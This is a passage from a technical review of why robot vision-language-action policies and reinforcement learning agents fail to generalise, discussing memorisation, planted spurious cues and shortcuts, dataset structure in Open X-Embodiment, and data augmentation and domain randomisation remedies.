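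They also argue that more data doesn't solve the problem. When objects could be anywhere on the table, going from 10,000 to 100,000 demonstrations changed SmolVLA's success rate from 2% to 1% and π0.5's from 4% to 6%. But their default training run was too short to test this properly. A hundred thousand demonstrations of 2.5 seconds, recorded 20 times a second, contain 5 million steps. The default run's 30,000 updates on batches of 128 use only 3.84 million, so the model would not have gone through the larger dataset even once. For π0.5, they also trained only the part that generates actions and kept the vision-language part fixed, which may have lowered its scores.

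### Looking for memorised movements inside the network

Several studies from 2026 look for memorised movements in a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute while the robot runs. Grant and colleagues recorded activations while a policy successfully performed one task. They then gave the policy a different scene and instruction, and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones at every step. The arm should reach for the bowl in the new scene if the recorded activations represented a goal such as "pick up the bowl", and repeat the old movement if they encoded a path.

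π0.5 repeated the old movement in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. SmolVLA (52.1%) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0%) did so much less consistently, although neither completed its new task in any trial.

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real robot arm. When they inserted recorded block-stacking activations during a task with a soft toy, the arm switched to block stacking in all 26 trials. In the reverse test, it switched to the soft-toy task in 18 of 26. They then moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 centimetres. With the recorded activations inserted, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials and grasped either air or whatever block was there.

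They interpret this as evidence that the policy ties movements to fixed coordinates, which would explain why VLAs fail when objects move, but the experiment doesn't establish that. In the main simulated experiment, they overwrote the activations in the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action network. By then, even a highly skilled robot would have located the object and worked out where to move, so copying those activations into another scene would make it repeat the old movement too.

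How the policy behaves without any interference is a better test of what it has learned. In the same real-robot experiment, the unmodified π0.5 went to the object's new position, so it was using the object's actual location, at least for that task and a move of that size.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much of a network's internal activity reflects memorisation. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set, many of which people can interpret. They called a feature general if it switched on at similar events in many episodes, such as whenever the gripper closed on something, and memorised if it stayed on through one episode or a few similar ones.

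By this measure, 97% of the features in π0.5's vision-language part were memorised after fine-tuning on LIBERO, and 89% after fine-tuning on the more varied DROID data. Some of the general features affected behaviour across tasks. One normally switched on when the gripper was above its target. When Swann and colleagues forced it to stay on, the arm approached the object and hovered over it without picking it up. When they forced on another feature, linked to carrying, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination. They tested each feature on three tasks, so π0.5 contains at least some components that work beyond a single recorded movement.

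The percentages are much less certain. Swann and colleagues labelled 30 features by hand for each dataset and trained a simple classifier to label thousands more. They used different classifiers for LIBERO and DROID, which could explain part of the difference between 97% and 89%. They also note that a feature can look memorised because it responds to something rare in the data. Counting features also doesn't measure how much each one influences the arm.

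Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, used a similar method with different measurements and an extra category, and got very different figures. They classed 64% of π0.5's visual features and 44% of its action features as memorised. Across the seven policies they studied, the share of visual features classed as memorised ranged from 10% in LingBot-VA to 99% in X-VLA. A figure such as 97% therefore depends heavily on how researchers define and label memorisation. Mai, Zhu and Do also describe their evidence as associative, not causal.

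Comparisons made with a single method are somewhat more useful. Swann and colleagues found that features became less general as fine-tuning on DROID continued, but not with knowledge insulation, a training method that stops action training from altering the vision-language part of the model. The differences were small, however. The classifier's median probability that a feature was general was 0.18 to 0.19 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.21 with knowledge insulation.

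### Recovering performance with one demonstration

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, explain more optimistically why VLAs fail when the view changes. They divide a VLA into a visual encoder, which turns the image into a description of where things are, and the rest of the model, which turns that description and the instruction into actions. They argue that a new camera angle distorts the description while the rest of the model still works. If so, correcting the description alone should restore performance.

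Their simplest correction works on visual tokens, the lists of numbers that the encoder produces for parts of the image. It replaces each token F with

F′ = (1 + γ) ⊙ F + β

where γ and β are lists of 2,048 numbers each, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The same γ and β apply to every token, so the correction has only about 4,000 adjustable numbers. Everything else in the model stays fixed. Li and colleagues fitted the correction using one human demonstration per task in the new conditions. They compared it with a larger change to the encoder's internal layers, and with fine-tuning across the whole model using a standard low-cost method.

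| π0.5 on LIBERO with new camera angles | Numbers adjusted | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0 | 48.5% |
| Rescaled visual tokens | 4,000 | 87.1% |
| Adapted visual encoder | 4.7 million | 90.8% |
| Fine-tuned across the whole model | 467 million | 90.3% |

Four thousand numbers, applied in the same way to every part of every image, are very unlikely to store new movements for 40 tasks. This is good evidence that π0.5 could already carry out the movements and that the new camera angle prevented it from doing so.

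The improvement that Li and colleagues found doesn't show whether those movements are memorised, because the recorded path is still correct when only the camera moves. The correction could have helped a model with a transferable skill locate the mug correctly, or it could have made the scene look familiar again to a model that repeats a memorised movement.

The evidence for a visual cause also comes almost entirely from camera changes. Without adaptation, π0.5 succeeded in 96.2% of trials with new lighting, 96.0% with new textures and 93.5% with image noise, so adaptation could improve these results only slightly. The benchmark didn't include trials with moved targets or changed instructions.

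The method also requires someone to record a demonstration of each task from the new viewpoint, so it isn't zero-shot. This takes far less work than retraining on thousands of episodes, and may be practical for a robot that stays in one place. It helps less if the robot moves between kitchens or people often bump the camera.

Li and colleagues' method could help decide between the two explanations. Researchers could use it to adapt π0.5 to a new camera angle with one demonstration, then move the mug or name a different object. The adaptation would have recovered a memorised movement if the arm still went to the mug's old place, and a skill if it went to the mug's new place or to the newly named object.

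## Experiments that plant a misleading cue in the training data

The tests described so far change the scene or the instruction after training. They can show that a policy relies on the camera angle, for example, but not what in the training data caused this. To find the cause, researchers can plant a cue by pairing a task-irrelevant factor, such as tile colour, with a particular action in every demonstration. After training, they remove the pairing and see whether the agent follows the cue or the task.

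Suppose every demonstration in a white-tiled kitchen shows the arm putting the mug on the shelf, and every demonstration in a grey-tiled kitchen shows it putting the mug in the sink. Researchers train one policy on these demonstrations and a second, the control, on the same movements with the tile colours shuffled. They then ask both policies to put the mug in the sink in the white-tiled kitchen. If the control does so and the first policy puts the mug on the shelf, the link between tile colour and task must have caused the mistake, because nothing else differed. An ordinary benchmark score can't show this, because its test scenes usually keep the links that exist in the training data.

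Experiments that plant a misleading cue in the training data show that a training method can produce a shortcut, but they don't show that a robot trained on a different dataset has learned the same one.

### Early experiments

Some of the first evidence came from policies trained by imitation that did worse when they had more information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a driving policy whose camera also shows the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The rule "brake when the light is on" fits nearly every frame of the recordings, but a car that follows it never starts braking, because the light only comes on after the brakes are applied. Causal confusion is the mistake of treating something that merely accompanies the expert's action as its cause.

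To test the idea, they trained imitation policies on two simple control tasks and three Atari games, adding the expert's previous action to the input, for instance as a small number in the corner of the screen. Comparison policies learned from the same demonstrations without this clue. All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those with the clue either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the comparison policies or never did. In Pong, the policy with the clue had a lower error on held-out demonstrations but scored fewer points, so the usual validation check would have selected the worse player.

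de Haan and colleagues also proposed a remedy. They trained one network with random parts of its input hidden, tried out different choices of what to hide, and kept the choice that earned the most reward. On the two control tasks this took only tens of practice episodes. On a real robot, though, those episodes would include the failures.

Later researchers have questioned how far these results extend. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the test environments were simplified and contained an artificial cue. It studies a more natural case, where a policy that sees recent frames learns to repeat its previous action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some researchers attribute such failures to covariate shift caused by the policy's own actions rather than to causal confusion. The two accounts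 are partly compatible, since a shortcut does no harm until the situation changes. The paper also says that nobody has shown that a remedy for one form of the problem works on another, except for general but resource-intensive remedies such as DAgger.

Reinforcement learning agents can pick up misleading cues too. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents playing *Sonic the Hedgehog* relied heavily on the on-screen timer, which correlates with progress through a familiar level. An agent shown only the scoreboard and timer could still reach the target score in training. Covering that part of the screen with a black rectangle during training raised the average reward on new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another.

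Song and colleagues then built a cleaner test in which the agent receives two encodings of the same situation, one that is the same in every level and one that is scrambled differently in each. With a single training level, a linear policy can put a share α of its weight on the stable encoding and 1 − α on the scrambled one. Every value of α produces the same actions in that level, so the training data underdetermine the policy, but only α = 1 works in a new level. They prove that in a one-step version of the problem, ordinary gradient descent never removes the scrambled share completely. They call the resulting failure observational overfitting, because the agent overfits to how the world looks, although the way the world works is the same in every level.

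### Running past the coin

CoinRun's standard levels already contain a misleading cue, because the coin is always at the right-hand end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on these levels, then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

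An agent trying to reach the coin would take a different path from one trying to reach the end of the level, so this failure is more informative than a crash would be. The agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. Agents reached it in 114 trials and went through it every time, which supports the explanation that they were simply moving right.

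The agents did not ignore the coin entirely, since they missed it less often than a policy that could not see it would have. When just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents missed the coin much less often, so a few examples that separate the two rules can help a lot. But a little variation is not always enough. In a maze game where the reward was always cheese in the top right corner, agents learned to go to the corner. They still partly relied on location when the cheese could appear anywhere in a small region around the corner, and stopped only when that region was quite large.

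### Searching for a wall colour

Of these early experiments, the one by Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024) is the closest to a home robot. In *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, they trained a simulated robot to find things such as a fridge or a bed in 20 three-room houses. All the kitchens had red walls, the bedrooms green and the living rooms blue. The researchers made all objects of each type look the same and removed windows and wall decorations, so that only wall colour would vary in the test.

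In new layouts with the usual colours, the agent succeeded in 68% of episodes. Repainting only the room containing the target reduced success to 30%. Success was lowest when the target room's old colour was moved to another room. The agent then often went straight to the wrong room, searched it and gave up, so these episodes were also shorter. If no room had the old colour, the agent searched more of the house. A search for the colour explains this pattern, while a general difficulty with unfamiliar walls would not.

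Their remedy uses CLIP, a network that produces comparable lists of numbers (features) for images and for text. The agent already saw through CLIP, so they could alter the apparent wall colour without redrawing any pictures:

new image features = image features + 50 × (features of "red wall" − features of "green wall")

Training used a randomly chosen pair of the three colours at every step. When the target room was repainted, success fell from 39% to 30% with this method and from 45% to 14% without it.

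These figures are for a version of the agent that feeds CLIP's output directly into its memory network. The other version, which had no protection against the shortcut, also scored 30% after repainting. So the method made the weaker version more robust but only brought it level with the stronger one. The method also requires someone to know about the bias and describe it in words. Hoftijzer and colleagues acknowledge that for a cue as simple as wall colour, randomising the simulator's colours may work just as well.

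### An audit of Open X-Embodiment

All these studies used small or artificial training data. Xing and colleagues asked whether the structure of a large robot dataset could create such cues by accident. They examined 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment, a selection used to pretrain several well-known policies.

They used two pretrained image networks to turn the first frame of each episode into a list of numbers, and scored the diversity of each sub-dataset as

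diversity = 1 / average of e^(−20d²)

where d is the distance between the lists for two episodes, and the average covers pairs of episodes. A nearly identical pair contributes about 1 to the average and a clearly different pair almost nothing. If one pair in ten is nearly identical and the rest are clearly different, the score is about 10.

Every sub-dataset scored far below vision datasets such as ImageNet. Even DROID, whose collectors aimed for variety, scored several orders of magnitude lower. This comparison is a little harsh, because ImageNet contains animals and vehicles that a kitchen robot will never need to recognise. The lack of overlap between sub-datasets is more worrying. In a plot of the image features, the vision datasets mix together, while the robot sub-datasets form separate clusters. Images from different sub-datasets are never very far apart, since most show an arm at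 a table, but they are rarely close enough to count as the same kind of scene.

The instructions hardly overlap either. Of 182,158 distinct tasks, only 165 occur in more than one sub-dataset, and fewer than 4% of pairs of sub-datasets share a task. The real overlap in skills is larger, because "put" and "place" count as different tasks here. Most sub-datasets have fewer than ten tasks.

Some sub-datasets are also fragmented internally. In one from Berkeley, the background and the tasks both changed over the same period, the background because people moved around, so the two became linked. In Language Table, another sub-dataset, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the task, so the policy can't use it as a cue to the task.

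A policy could thus use a scene's appearance to recognise which sub-dataset it resembles, and do a task from that sub-dataset. Xing and colleagues saw what looks like this behaviour in SIMPLER, a simulator that imitates scenes from the RT-1 and BridgeData V2 datasets. They told three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel, which is a Bridge task. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in RT-1. Because nobody planted this cue, the example is only suggestive, and the causal evidence has to come from the controlled experiments.

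### How separate datasets create a cue

Let u be a relevant factor, such as the position of the mug, and v an irrelevant one, such as the camera's viewpoint. Entropy, H, measures in bits how much a factor varies. A factor with one possible value has 0 bits of entropy, and one with four equally likely values has 2. Mutual information, I(u, v), is the number of bits that knowing v reveals about u.

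Xing and colleagues consider two sub-datasets of equal size that share no positions and no viewpoints. Within each sub-dataset, position and viewpoint are independent. The result then follows in four steps:

1. Describing a position takes 1 bit to say which sub-dataset it belongs to, plus the average entropy inside a sub-dataset. So H(u) = 1 + ½[H(u₁) + H(u₂)].
2. In the same way, H(v) = 1 + ½[H(v₁) + H(v₂)].
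3. The viewpoint reveals the sub-dataset, which is worth 1 bit. It reveals nothing more, because the factors are independent inside each sub-dataset. So I(u, v) = 1.
4. Normalised mutual information is 2I(u, v) / [H(u) + H(v)]. If C is the sum of the four entropies inside the sub-datasets, this equals 2 / (2 + C/2), or 4/(C + 4).

With one viewpoint and one position in each sub-dataset, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the factors are perfectly linked. With four equally likely viewpoints and four equally likely positions in each, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and the result is 1/3. The last column below shows how often a policy could guess the position correctly from the viewpoint alone.

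| Values in each sub-dataset | C | 4/(C + 4) | Correct guesses from viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 viewpoint, 1 position | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 viewpoints, 1 position | 4 | 1/2 | 100% |
| 1 viewpoint, 4 positions | 4 | 1/2 | 25% |
| 4 viewpoints, 4 positions | 8 | 1/3 | 25% |

Xing and colleagues interpret the formula to mean that diversity weakens the misleading link. The table supports this for positions but not for viewpoints. Going from one viewpoint to four halves the normalised score, but the position can still be predicted from the viewpoint every time. The mutual information stays at 1 bit in every row, so the score falls only because the total entropy grows. If more viewpoints help in practice, it must be for another reason, such as the shortcut becoming harder to learn.

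Overlap between the sub-datasets reduces the mutual information, and removes it if both contain the same values in the same proportions. The paper's upper bound for overlapping sub-datasets is too optimistic, because it drops to zero whenever they share all their values, even if the proportions differ. Suppose the camera and the mug are each on the left in 90% of one sub-dataset's episodes and 10% of the other's. Both sub-datasets then contain every value, but the camera's position still gives about 0.32 bits of information about the mug's. Collectors therefore need to match the proportions as well as the range of values.

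### Testing the idea in simulation

To test these ideas, Xing and colleagues planted a link between viewpoint and task in LIBERO's Spatial tasks, where the robot has to put a bowl on a red plate. The bowl's starting position and the matching instruction defined each task. They removed the second bowl that these scenes normally contain and built two sub-datasets, each with its own range of camera angles and its own bowl positions. In the test, they swapped the camera ranges. Human reviewers scored each trial 1 if the robot did the task paired with that viewpoint in training, 0 if it tried to follow the instruction and 0.5 if its behaviour was unclear. The average score is the "shortcut degree".

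The experiments tested three models: Diffusion Policy, which takes only images as input; MiniVLA, a VLA with fewer than a billion parameters; and π0, which had already been trained on large robot datasets. Widening the range of viewpoints within each sub-dataset reduced all three models' reliance on the shortcut, as did moving the two ranges closer together. In some cases, a model went from relying completely on the shortcut to having some success in the swapped scenes. Reliance on the shortcut usually faded before the model began to succeed, so a robot can stop following the wrong cue and still be unable to do the task.

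The viewpoint results don't fully separate the effects of diversity and distance, because widening the two ranges around fixed centres also brings their edges closer together. More varied bowl positions helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy, probably because it receives no instruction that could indicate which differences matter.

The sizes of these effects are a poor guide to how typical robots behave, because Xing and colleagues searched for settings where behaviour switched from one rule to the other, and chose different settings for each model. But the direction of the effect was consistent, and π0's pretraining did not prevent it.

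Extra variety can also make generalisation worse. In one experiment, MiniVLA trained with two viewpoints, one for each sub-dataset, and had some success in the swapped scenes. When the researchers gave each of the ten tasks its own viewpoint, success in those scenes fell to zero.

Picking out one of ten equally common tasks takes about 3.3 bits of information. With two viewpoints, the camera angle supplies 1 bit, and the policy has to get the rest from the instruction or the bowl. If each task has its own viewpoint, the camera angle supplies all 3.3 bits, and the normalised mutual information between viewpoint and task rises from 0.46 to 1. A laboratory that moves its camera each time it starts recording a new task would create this problem, even though its dataset would look more varied.

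None of this explains why the policies follow the viewpoint rather than the instruction, since both identify the task perfectly in training. Xing and colleagues suggest that networks first learn from the factor that differs most between sub-datasets. They show this for a linear model whose weights all start at zero, where the first training step changes each factor's weight in proportion to its covariance with the action. Doubling the distance between the two sub-datasets' viewpoints roughly doubles both that covariance and the change in the viewpoint's weight. In Open X-Embodiment, the images from different sub-datasets lie further apart than the instructions do, so networks would learn the visual cue first. This part of the argument is more of a hypothesis, because large networks needn't behave like linear models.

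### Breaking the link on a real robot

The real-robot experiment used a small arm, two cameras and a fine-tuned π0. In the basic set-up, 20 demonstrations from the left camera showed the arm putting a tissue bag on a plate, and 20 from the right camera showed it doing the same with a snack bag. Both bags were on the table every time, so only the instruction and the viewpoint consistently distinguished the two tasks. The test paired each instruction with the other camera's viewpoint.

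Xing and colleagues compared this with two remedies. The first added demonstrations of a third object recorded from both viewpoints. The second used an image-generating model to create the other camera's view for every training picture.

| Training data | Shortcut degree | Success with viewpoints swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus third object from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
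| Plus synthetic viewpoints | 0.15 | 55% |

Each swapped combination had only ten trials. The improvement over the original data is fairly convincing for both remedies, but the gap between 75% and 55% could easily be chance. The third object also came with additional demonstrations, which may have helped by themselves.

The third-object result is surprising because the new demonstrations never show the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left. A policy could still fit all the data with the rule "if the instruction names the third object, fetch it; otherwise, choose by viewpoint". If the three objects were equally common, the viewpoint would still provide two thirds of a bit of information about the task. Yet the reviewers saw no shortcuts. Once the policy had to use the instruction for some demonstrations, it apparently used it for the others too. Data collectors may therefore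 not need to record every object from every angle, although one experiment with three objects is weak evidence for a general rule.

A further experiment tied the object to several cues at once. The arm learned to handle a banana in front of the left camera with a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon in front of the right camera without one. In the test, both objects were on the table and the instruction named the one that had not been paired with that scene in training. To break the link between object and scene, a program cut the target out of each training picture, filled in the background, pasted the other object in its place, and put the original object back elsewhere as a distraction.

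This object swapping reduced the shortcut degree from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot. In SIMPLER, with scenes from RT-1 and Bridge, the shortcut degree fell from 1.0 to 0.68, so the policy still mostly followed the scene. The researchers measured only which object the robot went for, not whether it completed the task, because it was difficult to cut and paste objects accurately. Swapping objects in the images also left the recorded movements unchanged, and a grip recorded for a banana may not suit a watermelon.

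Xing and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. They did not identify which shortcuts the policies trained on Open X-Embodiment use. They measured the diversity of the images but couldn't properly measure the diversity of relevant factors such as object positions or grasps. They tried their augmentation methods only on small datasets, where generating new pictures is feasible and defects are easier to spot. Their real-robot tests were small and short.

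They advise data collectors to hold constant whatever is hard to vary and to vary the other factors systematically and independently. In support, they note that the developers of π0.5 and Google's Gemini Robotics largely avoided Open X-Embodiment and used more controlled datasets. The success of those models is weak evidence for the advice, much weaker than the planted-cue experiments, because the models also differ from older ones in many other ways.

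### Some models rely on visual cues more than others

Different models trained on the same data fail in different ways, so the dataset alone doesn't determine whether a policy learns a shortcut. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) planted the same kind of viewpoint cue in two LIBERO tasks and trained several VLAs on the data. They counted a trial as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl position than to the right one.

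They also built variants of SmolVLA with different backbones. The backbone is the pretrained vision-language model inside a VLA. SmolVLA-V1 uses an older version of SmolVLA's backbone. SmolVLA-VLM keeps the current backbone but starts the action-generating part from random weights, so it lacks SmolVLA's earlier training on robot actions. These are the results with the largest difference between viewpoints:

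| Model | Shortcut rate | Success, usual viewpoints | Success, swapped viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 62% | 10% |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 17% | 34% | 4% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 45% | 37% | 4% |
| π0 | 99% | 70% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 66% | 0% |
| MiniVLA | 100% | 50% | 0% |

SmolVLA is much smaller than π0 and never relied on the shortcut. When the researchers replaced SmolVLA's backbone with π0's, it became the most shortcut-prone of the variants. A backbone with better scores on general vision-language tests also led to many shortcuts, so those scores are a poor guide for choosing a backbone.

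SmolVLA's shortcut rate was zero, but it still failed nine times out of ten with the viewpoints swapped. It didn't go to the wrong bowl position, but it couldn't do the task from the new angle. The difference between the older and newer backbones is also uncertain, because each figure averages only three training runs and the shortcut rates for SmolVLA-VLM and SmolVLA-V1 had standard deviations of 28 and 26 points across runs. In another simulator, where the background colour was the cue, both variants took the shortcut in every trial, while SmolVLA never did. Earlier training on robot actions seems to matter there, as well as the backbone.

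The type of cue also matters. On a real two-armed robot, Gerigk and colleagues paired the colour of a cup with the side where the robot had to place it. SmolVLA took shortcuts in none of the trials and SmolVLA-V1 in 17.5%. When a blue towel in the background was also paired with one of the tasks, the rates rose to 27.5% for SmolVLA and 100% for SmolVLA-V1.

To find out where the cue takes effect, they compared the network's internal activity in a swapped scene with its activity in the two training situations:

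action margin = (distance to same task − distance to same cue) / distance between the two

A positive margin means the activity is closer to the situation with the same viewpoint than to the one with the same instruction. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, models with higher margins took more shortcuts (a rank correlation of 0.83). Researchers can compute the margin from the first frames of recorded episodes without running the robot.

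They then blocked information from the image or the instruction from reaching the part of the model that generates actions, one layer at a time. In the early layers, the image pushed the action towards the cue in all three models they examined. In SmolVLA, the instruction corrected this in later layers. In π0, the correction was weak or went the wrong way. A robust model can therefore still be influenced by the misleading cue in its early layers, as long as the instruction corrects the action later.

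Their remedy, task scrubbing, makes the visual cue less dependable during training. An extra classifier is trained to predict the task from the image features, while the features are adjusted to make it fail. Because the features keep changing, the instruction becomes an easier way for the policy to identify the task. In the LIBERO test, the shortcut rate fell to zero for every model in the table except π0.5, and success with swapped viewpoints rose to 73% for SmolVLA and 48% for π0. For π0.5, the method worked in two of three training runs, and success with the usual viewpoints fell from 66% to 45%. Penalising the policy for attending to the image worked much less well for the larger models, leaving π0 with a shortcut rate of 68%.

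These gains may be somewhat optimistic, because Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength of the scrubbing for each model partly by its success in the swapped scenes, which someone preparing a robot for an unknown kitchen couldn't do. The method also needs a task label for every demonstration, and they tested it with only two tasks at a time. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) adds a training objective, predicting features of a later moment that don't depend on the viewpoint, and this also reduced the policy's reliance on the same kind of planted viewpoint cue. Both methods are alternatives to collecting more varied data, but the planted cues in both papers are much simpler than the correlations among viewpoints, rooms and tasks in a dataset like Open X-Embodiment.

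## How data augmentation works and which gaps it has narrowed

Data augmentation usually alters the camera image and keeps the recorded action. For example, a program can take one demonstration of shelving a mug in a white-tiled kitchen, repaint the tiles grey, green and brown, and pair each new picture with the same movement. Tile colour then does not predict the correct movement, so a policy gains nothing by using it.

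### The invariance assumption

The method relies on the correct action staying the same when the picture changes. Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, state this assumption for reinforcement learning. Let f(s, ν) be the altered version of situation s, where ν stands for the random settings of the alteration, such as the new tile colour. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s. The alteration is acceptable if

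Q(s, a) = Q(f(s, ν), a) for every s, a and ν

Every action then has the same value in the altered situation as in the original, so the best action is also the same.

In imitation learning, the training objective becomes

minimise over π: average over (o, l, a) and ν of loss(π(f(o, ν), l), a)

where o is the recorded image, l the instruction, a the demonstrator's action, and the loss might be the squared distance between two movements. Ordinary imitation is the case where f leaves the image alone. Since every altered copy of an image has the same target action, a policy that reacts to the alteration has a higher loss than one that ignores it. The objective covers only the alterations that ν can produce, so a policy trained on grey, green and brown tiles may still react to a mirror.

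A reinforcement learning agent has no recorded action to copy, so some methods penalise inconsistency directly. *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes this as an extra term in the objective,

α × average over μ of D(π(· | s), π(· | f(s, μ)))

where μ is another random setting, D measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ between the original and the altered image, and α sets the weight of the penalty. A similar term keeps the estimates of Q consistent.

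### When the action has to change too

Mirroring the image changes which action is correct. If the arm reached left for a mug, the mirrored image shows the mug on the right, so the recorded action now goes the wrong way. The program also has to reverse the sideways part of the movement, swap "left" and "right" in the instruction, and mirror the arm's recorded joint angles. Mirroring the joint angles may not be possible if the arm isn't symmetrical. *rQdia* (2025) gives a similar example from reinforcement learning, where an agent earns reward for moving right and someone rotates the image.

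Shifting the whole picture by a few pixels leaves the recorded reach about right, because the mug, shelf and gripper all move by the same amount, much as they would if the camera had turned slightly. This may be why Xie and colleagues found that random cropping helped their real robot handle new camera angles.

Other edits, such as Xing and colleagues' object swaps, are only roughly valid, because the recorded grip may not suit the new object.

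### Image transformations in reinforcement learning

Kostrikov and colleagues found a sign of overfitting when they trained agents from pixels on simulated control tasks: larger image networks did worse than smaller ones. Their remedy, DrQ, takes each 84 × 84 pixel image from the agent's stored experience, pads every side with four pixels by repeating the edge, and crops a random 84 × 84 square, which shifts the image slightly. With these shifts, networks of all sizes did about equally well. DrQ also averages its estimates of Q over several shifted copies of each image to make the estimates less noisy.

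In *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested ten transformations without changing the learning algorithm. On a simulated walking robot, the score after 500,000 steps rose from 42 to 918. But as Laskin and colleagues point out, this benchmark tests agents in the environment where they trained. The result therefore shows much faster learning but does not measure generalisation to unseen environments.

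For that they used three Procgen games and tested on new levels. The table gives average scores over three training runs:

| Game | Training levels | No augmentation | Random crop | Colour jitter | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 100 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| BigFish | 200 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| StarPilot | 200 | 20.3 | 24.3 | 20.6 | 15.7 |
| Jumper | 200 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

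In BigFish, agents trained on 100 levels with cropping did better than agents trained on 200 levels without it. With 200 levels, rotation hurt performance in all three games, and no augmentation helped in Jumper, where the agent has to navigate a new map. Laskin and colleagues explain that Jumper tests generalisation to new layouts and probably requires an agent with memory. Shifting or recolouring the image doesn't give the agent new layouts to train on.

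These scores are only for new levels, so they don't show how much of the gap between training and new levels remained. The remaining gap was probably large, since Cobbe and colleagues needed far more training levels to close it in the same set of games.

The best transformation depends on how the test environments differ from the training ones. Laskin and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels of a modified CoinRun that used half of the game's visual themes, then tested them on levels that used the other half. Transformations that changed colours helped more than cropping did.

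*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (2020) describes weak augmentations, such as random cropping, as speeding up learning with little benefit for generalisation, and strong ones, such as passing the image through a filter with random weights, as improving generalisation but slowing learning. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also states that alterations which strictly preserve the value of every action don't add enough variety for agents to generalise well. The BigFish result is an exception, so this is a rule of thumb.

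### Domain randomisation

With a simulator, researchers can vary the scene itself and needn't edit pictures afterwards. Domain randomisation works like this:

1. Choose which properties to vary (colours, textures, lighting, camera position, perhaps friction and weight) and a range for each.
2. Draw new values at random at the start of every episode.
3. Train one policy on all the episodes.
4. Run the policy on the real robot without further training.

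In terms of contextual MDPs, the researchers make the training distribution p(c) wide enough to cover the real context. They hope the policy will then handle the real kitchen as it would any other random draw from that distribution.

Training in simulation can vary physics because the simulator computes the consequences. If a mug is made heavier, the agent's old grip fails, and the agent loses reward and learns a firmer grip, so there is no need to assume that the correct action stays the same. A program that edits recorded images can't vary physics this way because it can't compute how a heavier mug would have behaved.

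In Xie and colleagues' Factor World tests, adding randomised training environments greatly reduced the largest gap for any single factor. The test scenes came from the same simulator, so the result doesn't measure transfer to a real robot. *InfiNoVA* (Gottam, Rueckert and Dave, 2026) attributes the difficulty of that transfer to imperfect images and contact physics, and to physical variation that the simulator leaves out. Randomising over a wider range doesn't add the missing variation, because a simulator that doesn't model wet, slippery mugs can't generate one.

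### Edited buildings and extra routes

Agents in the Room-to-Room navigation benchmark train in only 61 buildings, and several methods try to create more from these. An early example is environmental dropout, which was used to train the EnvDrop agent. An image network represents each view as a set of numbers, and environmental dropout hides a random selection of them during training. It hides the same ones in every view of a building, so that the building resembles a slightly different one.

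Li, Tan and Bansal (2022) argue in *ENVEDIT* that nobody can tell what kind of building such a mask represents, so they edit the pictures themselves. One method repaints the panoramas in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Another reduces each view to a map of where the walls, chairs and lamps are, then generates a new picture from that map, sometimes with one kind of object left out. The rooms stay where they were, so the original instructions and routes still apply. In each training batch, half the routes use the original pictures and half use the edited ones.

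| Agent | Original buildings only | Best single kind of edit |
|---|---|---|
| EnvDrop, coarser image features | 51.3% | 56.5% |
| EnvDrop, finer image features | 55.1% | 58.2% |
| HAMT (pretrained) | 65.7% | 67.9% |

These are all success rates in unseen buildings. The gain shrinks as the starting agent gets better, presumably because better image features and pretraining already provide some of the same robustness. Li and colleagues' final system, which combines three HAMT agents trained on different edits, scored 76.9% in seen buildings and 68.9% in unseen ones. HAMT alone scored 76% and 66%, so the gap fell from about 10 points to 8.

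The amount of variation also mattered. In one set of tests, the success rate was 58.2% when each panorama had a single painting style. It fell to 55.9% when the style changed between views of the same spot, which makes a single room look inconsistent, and to 55.8% when a whole building kept one style, which provides less variety.

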